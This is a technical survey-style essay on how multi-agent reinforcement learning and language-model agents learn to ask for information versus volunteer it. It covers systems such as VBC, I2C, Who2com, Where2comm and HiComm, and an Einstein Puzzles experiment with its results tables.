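Agents might get round this by learning in stages. B first learns to send something generally useful, and A learns to use it. The effect of B's messages on A's error is then no longer small, and B only has to start adapting them to what A has sent. But if plain telling already removes most of A's errors, asking can add little, so there is little pressure to learn it.

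This all follows from how the methods work, but the experiments with DIAL and its successors didn't measure it. The closest thing to general support is an observation in *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2024) that learning to communicate typically requires instantaneous feedback from the agents that receive the messages and act on them. Of the 41 models the survey covers, 24 learn through gradients that pass from agent to agent. An agent that receives a question can't give that feedback straight away, because the question brings no benefit until the asker has used the reply.

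Designers can shorten the wait by rewarding the question itself. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) does this for language models that need figures from each other. Repeating a request that is still pending earns no reward, and leaving an answerable request pending brings a penalty on each relevant turn. The penalty discourages agents from ignoring requests but not from inventing answers, because an invented figure also clears the request.

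### Tasks that reward telling

Agents also have no reason to ask for information when the others can tell what they need or can simply send everything. Most of the standard tasks are like this. At a junction, every car knows that its position matters to the cars nearby, and the position fits in a single number. When predators search for prey, they all need the same fact, and the first to find the prey knows what to tell the others.

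The search for coloured patches is a partial exception. When all four agents were looking for red on a large map, TarMAC's filter did no better than a plain average, with a success rate of 89.5% for both. When the agents had different targets, the filter raised the success rate from 82.4% to 85.8%, but the margins of error overlap, so this is suggestive at best. An agent that passes a green patch may not know whether any other agent wants green. If sending messages carried a penalty, it would be useful for the agent that wants green to ask. But there was no penalty, so every agent could report whatever it passed and let the others pick out what they needed.

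In Zhu and colleagues' survey, 23 of the 41 models put no explicit restriction on communication. Asking helped in the lookup problem because B had a long table, couldn't guess which entry A needed and had to limit how many bits it sent. None of the tasks above meets all three conditions.

The best-supported explanation is that the tasks gave agents nothing to gain by asking. The gates that stayed open, the single number that did nearly as well as 64 and the filter that helped only when targets differed all support it. The argument about credit is sound, but agents with nothing to gain from a question wouldn't learn to ask even if credit were no problem. Separating the two explanations would require training the same kind of agents on a lookup task with a narrow two-way channel. If they still didn't ask, the tasks could no longer explain why.

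### How far the pattern holds now

Zhu and colleagues sort the 41 models by what the agents' messages contain, but have no category for requests. In 37 models, agents share existing knowledge, such as past observations. In the other 4, they share intentions and plans, or "imagined future knowledge" in the survey's terms.

Agents do send requests in at least one of the 37 models, Variance-based control. The survey classifies models by the information they pass on, not by who started the exchange, so it doesn't show that 37 of the 41 models only inform. It does show that researchers in the field have thought of communication as a problem of what an agent with knowledge should send, when and to whom.

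The usual measures reflect the same view. Positive signalling is a correlation between an agent's message and what it has observed or intends to do. Positive listening is the effect of a message on the receiver's beliefs or behaviour. A question could score well on both without anyone recognising it as a question. Zhu and colleagues add that researchers use these measures mainly in studies of emergent language, so most of the other work may contain occasional questions that no one has looked for. Researchers found reports where they did decode the messages, as in the prisoner, digit and car tasks.

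Work from 2025 and 2026 still mostly treats communication as informing. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what researchers have tried to improve in emergent communication: targeting, bandwidth, social influence and the stability of learning. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes learned protocols as ones where agents jointly optimise what to transmit and when. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents to communicate in human-defined language, but the agents learned to use it to describe their own observations.

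*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) has agents exchange several rounds of messages before each action, so they could reply to one another. But in its account of earlier methods, a query is still, as in TarMAC, a vector that an agent matches against the signatures of incoming messages.

*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) shows the pattern most clearly, in a formal model meant to cover most of the experimental work. At each step, every agent chooses a communication action, which determines what part of its private information it shares. Typically, the action is a row of 0s and 1s, one for each item the agent knows, and the items marked 1 are sent to all the other agents. The team then incurs a penalty for communicating, and everybody acts. The model has no action that lets an agent request something it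 doesn't know.

Research on gates also continues. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box because it learns from rewards alone and does not explicitly represent uncertainty or disagreement between agents' beliefs.

### Questions on an untyped channel

There is a good argument that designers needn't add a separate query action. Suppose A and B share a channel whose messages carry no labels, and A sends "my index is 7". Taken literally, this is a tell about A's situation. But if B has learned to reply with entry 7 of its table, the message does everything a question would do, and it passes the test because a different index gets a different reply. The "query" in Chu and Shen's experiment was in effect such a message, an error code that one agent passed to the agent with the manual.

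Goldman and Zilberstein's theorem on messages that carry equal penalties also supports the argument, because what A needs is part of what A has observed, so A can express it in a language of plain reports. Even the model of Liu, You and Zhang allows this. A can share the order it has just received, and at the next step B can use that order to choose what to share.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used CommNet for reading comprehension, where a program answers a question about a short story. They gave each sentence of the story to a separate agent and put the question into the first incoming message, which is otherwise empty. When the agents communicated, the average error over 20 types of question was 7.1%, compared with 15.2% when they worked independently. No part of the channel was reserved for questions, yet it carried one, and the agents' later messages could take account of it. But people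 wrote the question, put it in the right place and trained the network on correct answers, so no agent had to discover that asking was useful.

The channel must also allow B to send a message after hearing from A, and allow A to wait for that message. B must be able to distinguish A's message from everyone else's, which is difficult when the channel averages messages over a large team.

Both agents need a memory. If B replies with only a "1", A has to remember that it asked about aisle 7. When the channel is narrow, B also has to piece the question together from several messages. Suppose B knows about 64 aisles and the channel carries one bit per step in each direction, as in DIAL's digit task. A needs six steps to send the number of its aisle. B reads the last bit at step 7 and replies at once, and A has the answer at step 8. If B started sending its table at step 1 instead, A would get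 the answer at step 33 or 34 on average. So agents can ask questions even over a one-bit channel, if their networks can carry information from one step to the next, as DIAL's can.

A gate can delay or discourage a reply. In IC3Net, an agent decides at each step whether its gate will be open at the next. If B's gate is closed when A's question arrives, B's network can open it in response, but the reply goes out a step later than if the gate had been open. If the designer has also put a penalty on sending, B must have learned that answering is worth the penalty.

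An untyped channel that meets these conditions can carry any question a dedicated query action could, and some the designer didn't think of. Unlike a query in Melo and colleagues' planning model, it has no built-in reply, so A and B have to learn asking and answering together.

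## Variance-based control and other learned request-and-reply systems

Agents that have to learn to ask and to answer at the same time may learn neither. A designer can avoid this by fixing the form of the exchange in advance and leaving the rest to be learned in training. *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) does this with two rules: an agent asks for help when it is unsure what to do, and a teammate replies only if its information is likely to change the asking agent's choice.

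### How Variance Based Control works

In Variance Based Control (VBC), each agent's network first uses the agent's own observations to estimate a value for each possible action. The agent then compares the two highest values. In Zhang and colleagues' example, agent 1 has three actions with values of 0.1, 1.6 and 3.8. The gap between the top two is 3.8 − 1.6 = 2.2, which is above the threshold of 1.0, so agent 1 takes the third action without asking the other agents.

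Suppose the values were 0.1, 3.5 and 3.8 instead. The gap is now 0.3, so agent 1 broadcasts a request. Each teammate has a message ready with one number per action, and agent 1 adds the numbers it receives to its own values. A reply of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 gives totals of 0.3, 4.4 and 3.9, so agent 1 switches to the second action. A reply of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would raise all three values equally and leave its choice unchanged. A teammate therefore replies only if the variance of its numbers, which measures how much they differ from one another, reaches a second threshold.

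These two thresholds split the job of estimating a query's value. The asker checks how close its choice is, and its teammates check how much their messages could change it. Both checks are approximate. With three actions, a message whose variance is below 0.1 can shift the gap between two actions by at most 0.77. One such message can't reverse a gap of 1.0, but two together could.

The agents train centrally and act separately afterwards, which Amato describes as the most common arrangement in the field. Training minimises this loss, summed over time steps:

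```
loss   = (target − Q_team)²  +  λ × (sum of the variances of all agents' messages)

target = reward now  +  γ × (highest Q_team at the next step)
```

`Q_team` is the estimated value of the whole team's actions, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The first term is the usual error in that estimate. The second penalises messages whose numbers vary, so a message keeps its variation only if it improves the estimates enough to outweigh the penalty. Agents learn to send nearly equal numbers when they have nothing useful to add, and omitting these messages does little harm. For a simplified version that stores values in a table, Zhang and colleagues proved that the penalty shifts the learned values from the optimal ones by at most an amount proportional to λ.

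During training, every agent's network receives messages from all its teammates. The thresholds apply only when the trained agents play, and Zhang and colleagues searched for settings that worked well. VBC agents therefore learn to tell, and a fixed rule then turns their tells into replies. No agent has to discover that asking is useful, so VBC avoids the credit problem that DIAL's agents would face with questions.

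### Results in StarCraft

Zhang and colleagues tested VBC on six battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only part of the map. The armies were equal in three battles, and the agents were outnumbered in the other three, for example with six units against 24. The comparison included two methods without communication, a method called SchedNet that lets about half the agents broadcast at each step, and a version of VBC with full communication.

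In all six battles, the methods that used communication won more often than those that didn't. VBC did about as well as full communication, and better in some battles. Under VBC, between 4% and 36% of the possible pairs of agents communicated at a given step, depending on the battle, compared with 33% to 67% under SchedNet. When six units fought eight, the six communicated mostly at the start, while lining up along the edge of the map so that the enemy couldn't surround them. They communicated again when deaths broke up the line.

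In a separate navigation task with six agents, VBC used 8.8% of the possible communication pairs. It averaged 0.17 collisions, about the same as full communication (0.16) and far fewer than a method without communication (1.87).

These results show that a small amount of communication was enough, but they don't isolate the effect of asking. The full-communication agents had neither the variance penalty nor the thresholds, so VBC's advantage over them could come from cleaner messages. A more informative comparison would drop the request and let each agent send whenever its message varied enough. If that did equally well, the receiver wouldn't need to ask first.

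### Calls for help and specific questions

A VBC request contains no data, so it takes little bandwidth. It is a *call for help*, equivalent to "does anyone know something useful?" A *specific question*, such as "is aisle 7 blocked?", also identifies what the asker wants to know. In VBC, a teammate sends the same message regardless of who asks or what that agent is unsure about.

A call for help has no content to change, so it can't pass the earlier test of changing A's message. Whether A calls affects B's behaviour but not the content of B's reply.

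Calls for help can reduce the number of messages, but they don't shorten the replies. In the lookup problem, B would still have to send its whole table. A call is enough when the asker always wants the same kind of information, such as B's position before each handover. The query in Xuan and colleagues' planning model works this way.

### I2C: whom to ask

Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, introduced I2C, in which agents call on particular teammates for help. The request is a single number, and the reply is an encoding of everything the teammate observes. Agents learn which of the teammates they can see are worth asking:

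1. During training, a central network estimates the team's reward for any combination of actions, given everyone's observations.
2. These estimates show how likely A would be to choose each action if it took B's action into account, and how likely if it did not.
3. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is B's effect on A.
4. If the effect reaches a threshold, the training program labels the situation as one where A should ask B. A's own network learns to predict this label from A's observation and B's identity.

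I2C measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

```
effect of B on A  =  Σ  P(a | B's action) × ln [ P(a | B's action) / P(a) ]
```

Suppose A and B are both approaching a narrow doorway, and B is about to enter. If A took B's action into account, it would go ahead with probability 0.1 and wait with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it would choose each with probability 0.5. The effect of B's action on A is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37 nats. If B is far away, its action doesn't change A's probabilities, so the effect is zero.

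This calculation measures how much B's *action* matters to A, not how much B's knowledge does, because both sets of probabilities already use everyone's observations. Suppose B has driven past aisle 7 and then parked out of the way. B knows whether the aisle is blocked, but its next action makes no difference to A, so training would label B as not worth asking. I2C's measure therefore suits agents that must avoid getting in each other's way better than agents that need facts from each other.

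The main test was of the first kind. Seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks without colliding:

| Communication | Landmarks occupied, on average |
|---|---|
| I2C | 6.13 |
| With random visible teammates, about as often as I2C | 4.79 |
| With all visible teammates | 4.69 |
| None (a standard method called MADDPG) | 4.25 |

The comparison with random teammates is the most useful because it shows that the agents benefited from choosing whom to ask, not just from communicating less. I2C agents contacted more than 80% of their visible teammates early in a run, while they were deciding who would go where, and only about 10% by the end.

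For the traffic junction, Ding and colleagues measured the effect of the other cars' messages instead of their actions. This measure would take the parked robot's knowledge into account, but with it the cars learned only when to ask all the others, not whom to ask. Adding the method to TarMAC cut communication by 34% on the medium version of the task and 37% on the hard version, where the success rate rose from 89.2% to 92.2%.

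### Who2com and When2com: a handshake

Researchers in cooperative perception, where vehicles or drones combine their sensor data to recognise what is around them, developed requests with more content. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Who2com*, studied five drones, one of which had a blurred and noisy camera image. That drone had to label each part of its view as road, building and so on. It got help through a three-step handshake:

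1. *Request.* The drone compresses its poor image into a vector of eight numbers and broadcasts it.
2. *Match.* Each of the other drones calculates how well its own image fits the request and sends back a score.
3. *Connect.* The first drone picks the highest score and receives that drone's feature map, a large array of numbers that describes its image.

During training, the asking drone receives a blend of all the feature maps, weighted by their scores. Gradients from its labelling errors can then improve both the requests and the scores without anyone specifying which drone it should have asked. As with VBC, agents share everything during training, and communication is restricted only afterwards.

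Liu and colleagues also replaced the request with a constant vector, which in effect turned it into a call for help. The table shows the percentage of the image that the asking drone labelled correctly.

| Setting | Learned request | Constant request |
|---|---|---|
| Another drone has a clear copy of the view | 84.57 | 65.31 |
| Partly overlapping views, accurate positions | 80.42 | 78.10 |
| Partly overlapping views, inaccurate positions | 79.44 | 79.34 |
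| Random exploration, accurate positions | 80.97 | 80.69 |

The content of the request mattered a great deal in the first setting. Drones without a learned request found the best helper 25.5% of the time, about the same as choosing among four at random. A badly chosen helper could also lower accuracy. With the constant request, the drone was less accurate than the 68.79% it achieved from its poor image alone.

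In the other three settings, the asking drone also sent its position, which the other drones used to convert their images to its viewpoint. They could then work out how much of its view they covered, so sending the position served much the same purpose as asking a question, like sending "my index is 7" on an untyped channel.

Who2com always fetches a feature map, even when the drone's own image is good enough. In *When2com* (2020), Liu, Tian and colleagues added a score for how well a drone's request matches its own data. The scores for all the drones, including the asker, add up to 1, and the asker ignores any below an equal share. With five drones, an equal share is 0.2. If the asker's own score is 0.85, the other four scores total 0.15, so each is below 0.2 and the asker fetches nothing. It still broadcasts the short request every time, but it learns when to fetch the long reply.

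In a test where several drones had noisy images, When2com scored 57.3 out of 100 for how well its labelled regions overlapped with the true ones. Who2com scored 44.0 and used more bandwidth, at 0.5 megabytes per frame compared with 0.385. When the drones' views overlapped only partly, the scores were much closer, at 40.8 and 38.8, and When2com used slightly more bandwidth.

A handshake request is more specific than a call for help, since its content determines which drone replies, though not which part of its data that drone sends. The chosen drone sends a feature map of its whole view, even if the asker has trouble with only one corner.

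### Where2comm: a map of what is missing

In *Where2comm*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022) let agents request information about particular places. They objected that When2com matches agents with similar views, which don't necessarily need anything from each other. In Where2comm, agents look for information that one has and another lacks.

Each agent divides the area into small cells and estimates how confident it is that each contains an object. Its request map is 1 minus this confidence. In the first round, no agent has received a request yet, so each broadcasts its data on the cells where it is most confident, along with its request map. From the second round on, an agent multiplies its own confidence by the other agent's request and sends the cells with the highest results:

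| Cell | A's confidence | A's request | B's confidence | B's priority for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hidden from A by a lorry | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Car that both can see | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Empty road | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The request is specific, because changing A's map changes which cells B sends. It is also long, with 192 × 352 = 67,584 cells in Hu and colleagues' drone data. But it is crude, because A asks as strongly about the empty road as about the hidden car. Low confidence can mean either that A sees nothing there or that it can't see the place at all, so the system has to use B's confidence to tell them apart.

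Where2comm matched the best earlier detection results with 105 times less communication on real-world road data, and more than 100,000 times less on one simulated dataset. Much of this reduction may come from sending only selected cells, which doesn't require a request. A single round, which involves only telling, already did well. Second and third rounds further improved the balance between accuracy and bandwidth. Requests may explain that improvement, but so may the extra chances to combine data, and Hu and colleagues didn't report a test of later rounds without the request maps.

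The designs leave different parts of asking to training:

| System | When to ask | Whom to ask | What to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBC | Fixed threshold on learned values | Everyone | Not specified |
| I2C, main version | Learned for each visible teammate | Learned | Not specified |
| Who2com | Always | Learned | Learned, but only affects who replies |
| When2com | Request always sent; learns when to fetch the reply | Learned | Learned, but only affects who replies |
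| Where2comm | Every round | Everyone at first, then agents with useful cells | Fixed formula applied to learned confidence |

### Requests in cooperative perception since 2025

Requests are now common in cooperative perception. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) reports that in research on choosing what to share, a vehicle typically broadcasts a query and its neighbours return only selected information. In *Birdcast* (2026), several vehicles may want overlapping information, so a roadside unit groups their requests and sends each group a shared reply.

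Some of this work makes the request map more precise. CoSDH, a 2025 system, identifies where a vehicle needs help by how few laser measurements it has of a place. *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (Hao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds places that a drone can see but can't interpret confidently. This raised the score for predicting where vehicles would go only slightly, from 0.496 to 0.501. Selecting replies by what the sender had detected raised it further, to 0.519.

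Hao and colleagues also compare requesting with telling. When the drones shared their finished detections without requests, they scored 0.514 and used about 0.01 megabits per second. Who2com scored 0.443 and When2com 0.458, although both exchanged feature maps at about 100 megabits per second. Hao and colleagues' full system scored 0.535, also at about 0.01 megabits per second. Sending everyone a compact message can therefore work better than making a well-aimed request for a large one, much as Chu and Shen's compressed tables often made a question unnecessary.

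In *INTACT* (2026), Li, Yuan and colleagues distinguish two types of query that a car can send. It can request evidence about an object it has tentatively detected, or information about a place it may have missed. The other cars return data only for the requested places. The query's type helps the asking car choose between replies but doesn't change what the other cars send, so only the location makes the request specific.

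Removing these queries lowered INTACT's detection score from 0.801 to 0.637 when the helper was a car with a camera. This drop may show how much the network depends on its query component rather than how much the answers add, because the full system scored almost exactly the same with three very different helpers, and close to what the asking car achieved alone. Results on real-world data are more encouraging. On a less strict measure, Li and colleagues' score rose from 0.678 with one helper to 0.712 with two and 0.721 with three.

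Better perception doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Be My Eye* (2026) points out that When2com and Where2comm mainly optimise what agents perceive, not what they do next. A car might use bandwidth to identify a parked van on a street it will never enter. That query has zero value by the measure used for aisle 7. VBC and I2C at least base their requests on the choice of action.

### Learning a specific question from rewards

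HiComm brings specific questions back to reinforcement learning. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, designed it for observations that fall naturally into groups, such as a computer network whose machines belong to subnets. At each step, an agent that defends the network goes through three choices:

1. It forms a query from what it has observed and what it is missing, and picks a subnet to ask about.
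2. It picks the teammate that best fits the query and that subnet, and sends the query and the subnet's number.
3. The teammate picks one machine in the subnet and returns its own data on that machine, unaltered.

Making the choices one at a time keeps the learning problem small. The agents choose among 8 subnets, then 4 possible teammates, then the 16 machines in a subnet, which makes 28 options in all. Making all three choices at once would mean choosing among 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 combinations.

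HiComm deals with the credit problem in two ways. Gradients pass through all three choices, so training can use an error in the asker's action to improve both the question and the selection of the answer. Training also includes a term that favours gaining information. The reply always has a meaning because it is a real entry from the teammate's observations. Zhao and colleagues report that HiComm matched or outperformed other learned methods with up to 23 times less communication per receiver.

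Agents in HiComm learn both whom to ask and what to ask about, and a request with a different subnet number gets data from a different subnet. But they ask at every step, so they don't learn when a question is worth sending, and they can ask only about the groups that the environment supplies. Language-model agents can put their questions into words. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* trains such agents to choose which items to request, and *Ask on Demand* (2026) adds a learned gate that approves or blocks each question.

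## Einstein Puzzles: agents that may only tell, only ask, or do both

VBC, Who2com and HiComm differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether asking or telling works better. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma et al., 2025) compared the two directly. Pairs of language-model agents played the same game under four sets of rules, which let them only tell, only ask, do both, or not communicate.

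### The game

In a classic Einstein puzzle, the player works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Peng and colleagues turned this into a game for two players, A and B, who sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin at each corner. A can reach the two bottom bins, B can reach the two top ones, and both can reach a shared bin in the middle. Every object starts in front of one player and belongs in one of the corner bins, which may be on the other player's side.

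One clue gives the correct corner for one object. Each of the others gives the relative position of two objects, which may belong in the same corner, in the same row (the left and right corners on one player's side), in the same column (facing each other across the table) or in diagonally opposite corners. Together the clues allow only one solution, and every clue is needed. Each player gets some of the clues and doesn't know which ones the other has.

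Here is a small example with three objects:

| | A, at the bottom | B, at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Bear, key | Cup |
| Clues | The bear goes in the top-left corner. The cup and the key go in the same column. | The bear and the cup go in the same row. |

The players take turns. On each turn, a player can move one object, share one clue, ask about one object or pass. Messages therefore use up moves, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. If A begins by telling, the game takes five:

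1. A tells B that the bear goes in the top-left corner.
2. B puts the cup in the top-right corner, because it belongs in the same row as the bear.
3. A puts the bear in the shared bin.
4. B moves the bear to the top-left corner.
5. A puts the key in the bottom-right corner, in the same column as the cup.

If A waits for a question, the game takes six moves. A puts the bear in the shared bin, B asks about it and A replies. The other three moves are one each for the cup, the key and the bear.

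B can also guess. The game rejects a wrong placement, and the player loses only that turn. Once A has put the bear in the shared bin, B can infer that it belongs in one of the top corners and try one. If A passes while waiting, the game takes five moves when B guesses right and six when B guesses wrong, so guessing is no worse than asking in this example.

### Four conditions and a verifier

The four conditions were:

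- *Tell only.* Agents can share clues whenever they like but can't ask for any.
- *Ask only.* Agents can ask about an object. They can share a clue only if their partner has asked about an object in it.
- *Both.* Agents can share and ask freely.
- *Neither.* Agents can only move objects or pass.

Ask-only agents can answer questions, so the experiment compares unprompted telling with asking and replying. Each question names an object, which makes it more specific than VBC's calls for help.

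Peng and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on solutions from a planner, a program that searches for short solutions under the rules of each condition. The training used 1,000 solutions, or about 10,000 moves, from games with four, five or six objects. Some models learned to output only a move. Others learned to write a few sentences of reasoning first, imitating explanations that GPT-4o had written for the planner's moves. Two copies of the same model then played 300 new games together, with a limit of 30 moves per game.

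In some tests, a verifier checked moves before the agents played them. The model proposed four moves, and the agent played the first one that passed. The verifier ruled out moves that were physically impossible, messages that told the partner nothing new, and placements that contradicted what the agent could know. It found contradictions by combining clues. For example, if the bear and the cup share a row, and the cup and the key share a column, then the bear and the key must be diagonally opposite. The verifier needs no training, but it does some of the agent's reasoning.

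### Asking beat telling

The table shows the percentage of games that Llama 3.1 8B completed.

| Condition | Move only | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27.3 | 58.7 | 89.3 |
| Ask only | 33.7 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Tell only | 26.0 | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| Neither | 84.7 | 38.3 | 54.3 |

Among agents that reasoned first, ask-only pairs completed almost 20 percentage points more games than tell-only pairs. With 300 games in each condition, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pairs that could do both led ask-only pairs by two points, which could easily be due to chance, although the lead grew to nearly seven points with the verifier.

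The other two models, Llama 3 and Qwen, also did much better when they could only ask than when they could only tell. When they reasoned first, the gap was 26 points for Llama 3 and 22 for Qwen. It is less clear whether agents that can ask also benefit from being able to volunteer information. Qwen completed more games when it could do both (44.7%) than when it could only ask (39.3%), but Llama 3 completed fewer (29.7% compared with 52.3%).

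The three conditions ranked in the same order for Llama 3.1 on games with seven or eight objects, which were larger than any in its training. With reasoning and the verifier, it completed 76.0% of these games when agents could both tell and ask, 61.0% when they could only ask and 41.0% when they could only tell.

### Ten messages to share two clues

Much of what the tell-only agents shared was repetition. Peng and colleagues counted a tell as redundant if either agent had already communicated the same information. Without the verifier, 79% of tells were redundant in the tell-only condition, 60% when agents could do both, and under 1% when they could only ask. Together with the total number of moves, the published error rates imply roughly these averages per game:

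| | Both | Ask only | Tell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.5 | 2 | – |
| Tells, including replies | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Tells that weren't redundant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agents in all three conditions shared about two new clues per game, but tell-only pairs took ten messages to do it and ask-only pairs took four. Agents that could do both mostly told and asked only about one question every two games, yet they did about as well as the ask-only agents. A few questions at the right moment may have been enough, but each condition also had its own training examples, so something else in those examples may explain the result.

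The ask-only agents got replies to about 90% of their questions, and Peng and colleagues recorded practically no replies with wrong or irrelevant information. The replies therefore depended on what the other agent had asked, which is the test for a real question. But the agents didn't always choose their questions well, since one in eight was about an object whose place the asker already knew.

Redundant tells explain part of the gap in success between asking and telling. In a separate test, a simpler verifier filtered out only pointless messages. The tell-only agents' success rose from 37.0% to 46.0%, while the ask-only agents' success barely changed, at 55.3%, which roughly halved the gap. Redundant tells may explain more of the gap than this test shows, because a verifier can choose only among the four moves the model proposes. Even with the full verifier, 69% of the tell-only agents'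 tells were redundant.

An agent may also repeat itself because it is stuck. A tell-only agent that doesn't know where an object goes can't ask, so it can only guess, pass or share something. If it keeps repeating a clue until the game runs out of moves, the repetition wastes turns, but it also results from the agent missing a clue.

### Agents that did well without communicating

Some agents did best when they couldn't communicate. Without reasoning or the verifier, silent pairs completed 84.7% of games with Llama 3.1 and 81.3% with Llama 3. With the verifier, these figures rose to 94.3% and 97.7%, above every result for agents that could communicate. This didn't happen with Qwen, whose silent pairs completed only 34.7% of games without the verifier.

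The silent agents succeeded by trying one corner after another. When the game rejects a placement, the agent learns something, much as it would from its partner's reply. An attempt takes one move, while a question and its reply take two, and the reply may give only the object's relation to another object. Each player can reach just two corners, so it has few wrong ones to try. The planner's examples for this condition included agents trying several corners in turn, and the models learned to do the same.

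Einstein Puzzles are therefore a weak test of whether agents need to communicate. In the example of aisle 7, finding out first was valuable because a blocked aisle delayed the robot by thirty seconds. In these puzzles, a wrong guess usually wastes one move. If a wrong placement broke the object, an agent that had to make three fifty-fifty guesses would succeed one time in eight, and asking a question would be far more useful.

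The comparison between asking and telling is still informative, because agents in both conditions could also guess and the game treated their mistakes the same way. When the agents reasoned first, pairs that could both ask and tell also did better than silent pairs, completing 58.7% of games compared with 38.3%, while tell-only pairs did no better than silent ones. But the experiment doesn't show that agents need questions, or any other messages, to solve these puzzles.

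Peng and colleagues argue that the silent agents lacked a true understanding of the rules, but their own error counts give this only limited support. The silent Llama 3.1 agents misapplied the clues in 30% of their placements, compared with 35% to 38% for the agents that communicated. The silent agents stood out for guessing wrong more often, in 18% of their placements compared with 8% to 12% for the others.

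### Partners with different abilities

Peng and colleagues also paired Llama 3.1 agents from different conditions, all with the verifier:

| One agent | The other agent | Games completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 89.3 |
| Both | Ask only | 78.7 |
| Both | Neither | 78.7 |
| Both | Tell only | 67.3 |
| Ask only | Tell only | 41.0 |

Pairing an ask-only agent with a tell-only agent gave the worst results, far below two ask-only agents (82.7%) or two tell-only agents (65.3%). The ask-only agent may share a clue only when its partner asks, and the tell-only agent can't ask, so it never receives those clues and has to guess. Such a mismatch could easily happen when different companies build the agents, which is a reason to give every agent both abilities.

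The silent partner did surprisingly well, but it was the version of Llama 3.1 that had become good at guessing, so its score shows little about how well an agent copes with a partner that never answers.

### Playing with people

In the human study, 30 people each played twelve games with Llama 3.1 agents that had the verifier. The games had four, six or eight objects. Every participant played with agents from all four conditions, without knowing that the agents differed. The participants themselves could always both tell and ask.

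| Agent's condition | Games completed (%) | Moves per game |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 92.2 | 19.0 |
| Ask only | 87.8 | 19.1 |
| Tell only | 77.8 | 22.1 |
| Neither | 91.1 | 18.8 |

The tell-only agent was again the weakest, mainly because pairs playing with it completed only 46.7% of the eight-object games. Its ten-point gap to the ask-only agent is less certain than the gaps between pairs of agents because it is based on 90 games per condition.

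The silent agent did as well as the agent that could both tell and ask, but its games had more rejected placements, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. The agent that could do both used about as many moves on messages as it saved by having fewer placements rejected.

Even where communication doesn't raise the success rate, it can make an agent easier to work with. Participants found the silent agent the most confusing and the agent with both abilities the least, and they rated the latter's information as more useful. They also rated the ask-only agent higher than the silent one for making good use of what they had shared. Although the silent agent never answered, participants sent it about three messages per game, as many as they sent the agent with both abilities.

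### Is asking easier to learn than telling?

Peng and colleagues suggest that useful telling is harder to learn than useful asking. An agent that tells has to work out what its partner already knows, what would still help and when to share it, while an agent that asks only has to recognise what it doesn't know itself. They add that this may be why having both abilities worked best, since a question shows the other agent what would be useful to share.

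This is compatible with the earlier argument that queries are harder to learn than tells, because the two apply to different kinds of training. DIAL's agents would have had to invent questions and answers from rewards alone. In the Einstein Puzzles, the messages already had meanings and the planner demonstrated both asking and answering, so the agents only had to learn which message to send. Melo and colleagues also considered asking the easier problem for a planner.

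The redundant tells don't fit the explanation well. An agent doesn't need to understand its partner to avoid repeating a clue, because the full history of the game is in its prompt. The gap that remained after the simpler verifier filtered out pointless messages fits better, since it may come from sharing the wrong clue or sharing the right one too late.

The training data may also help explain this result. The planner searches whole sequences of moves for short solutions, so which clue it has a player share can depend on what the partner needs. A model that imitates the player can't see the partner's clues, so the choice may seem arbitrary given its prompt. The planner's questions follow a simpler rule. The player asks about an object whose place it doesn't know, which the model can check from its own prompt. This supports the idea that asking is easier to learn, but only for agents that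 learn by imitating such a planner.

The planner's solutions also show that asking isn't inherently better than telling in this game. The shortest solutions relied mostly on unprompted telling, so Peng and colleagues added some that were one or two moves longer to give the models enough examples of questions. A game with six objects has only six clues, so an agent with three of them can share them all in three moves. Asking also saved little in the lookup problem when the table was short.

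Stronger models might simply share everything they know. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), two agents see different parts of a small puzzle and exchange messages to solve it. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 reliably solved it by sharing complete information, though most of the models tested didn't do so by default. An agent that shares everything once doesn't need to know what its partner lacks, so the tell-only agents' difficulties may partly reflect the limits of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Such models also depend heavily on their training examples. When *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* reused Einstein Puzzles to test whether collaboration skills transfer, an untrained Qwen3-8B solved only 3.6% of them.

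There is some evidence that asking helps from models that had no planner to imitate. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models without extra training. They gave pairs of agents puzzles that a single agent could usually solve with all the information. Successful pairs asked each other specific questions more often than failed pairs did, especially on puzzles where the agents had to satisfy a set of constraints. In one failed game, similar to an Einstein puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues for seven messages without asking for any, and got one of twelve answers right.

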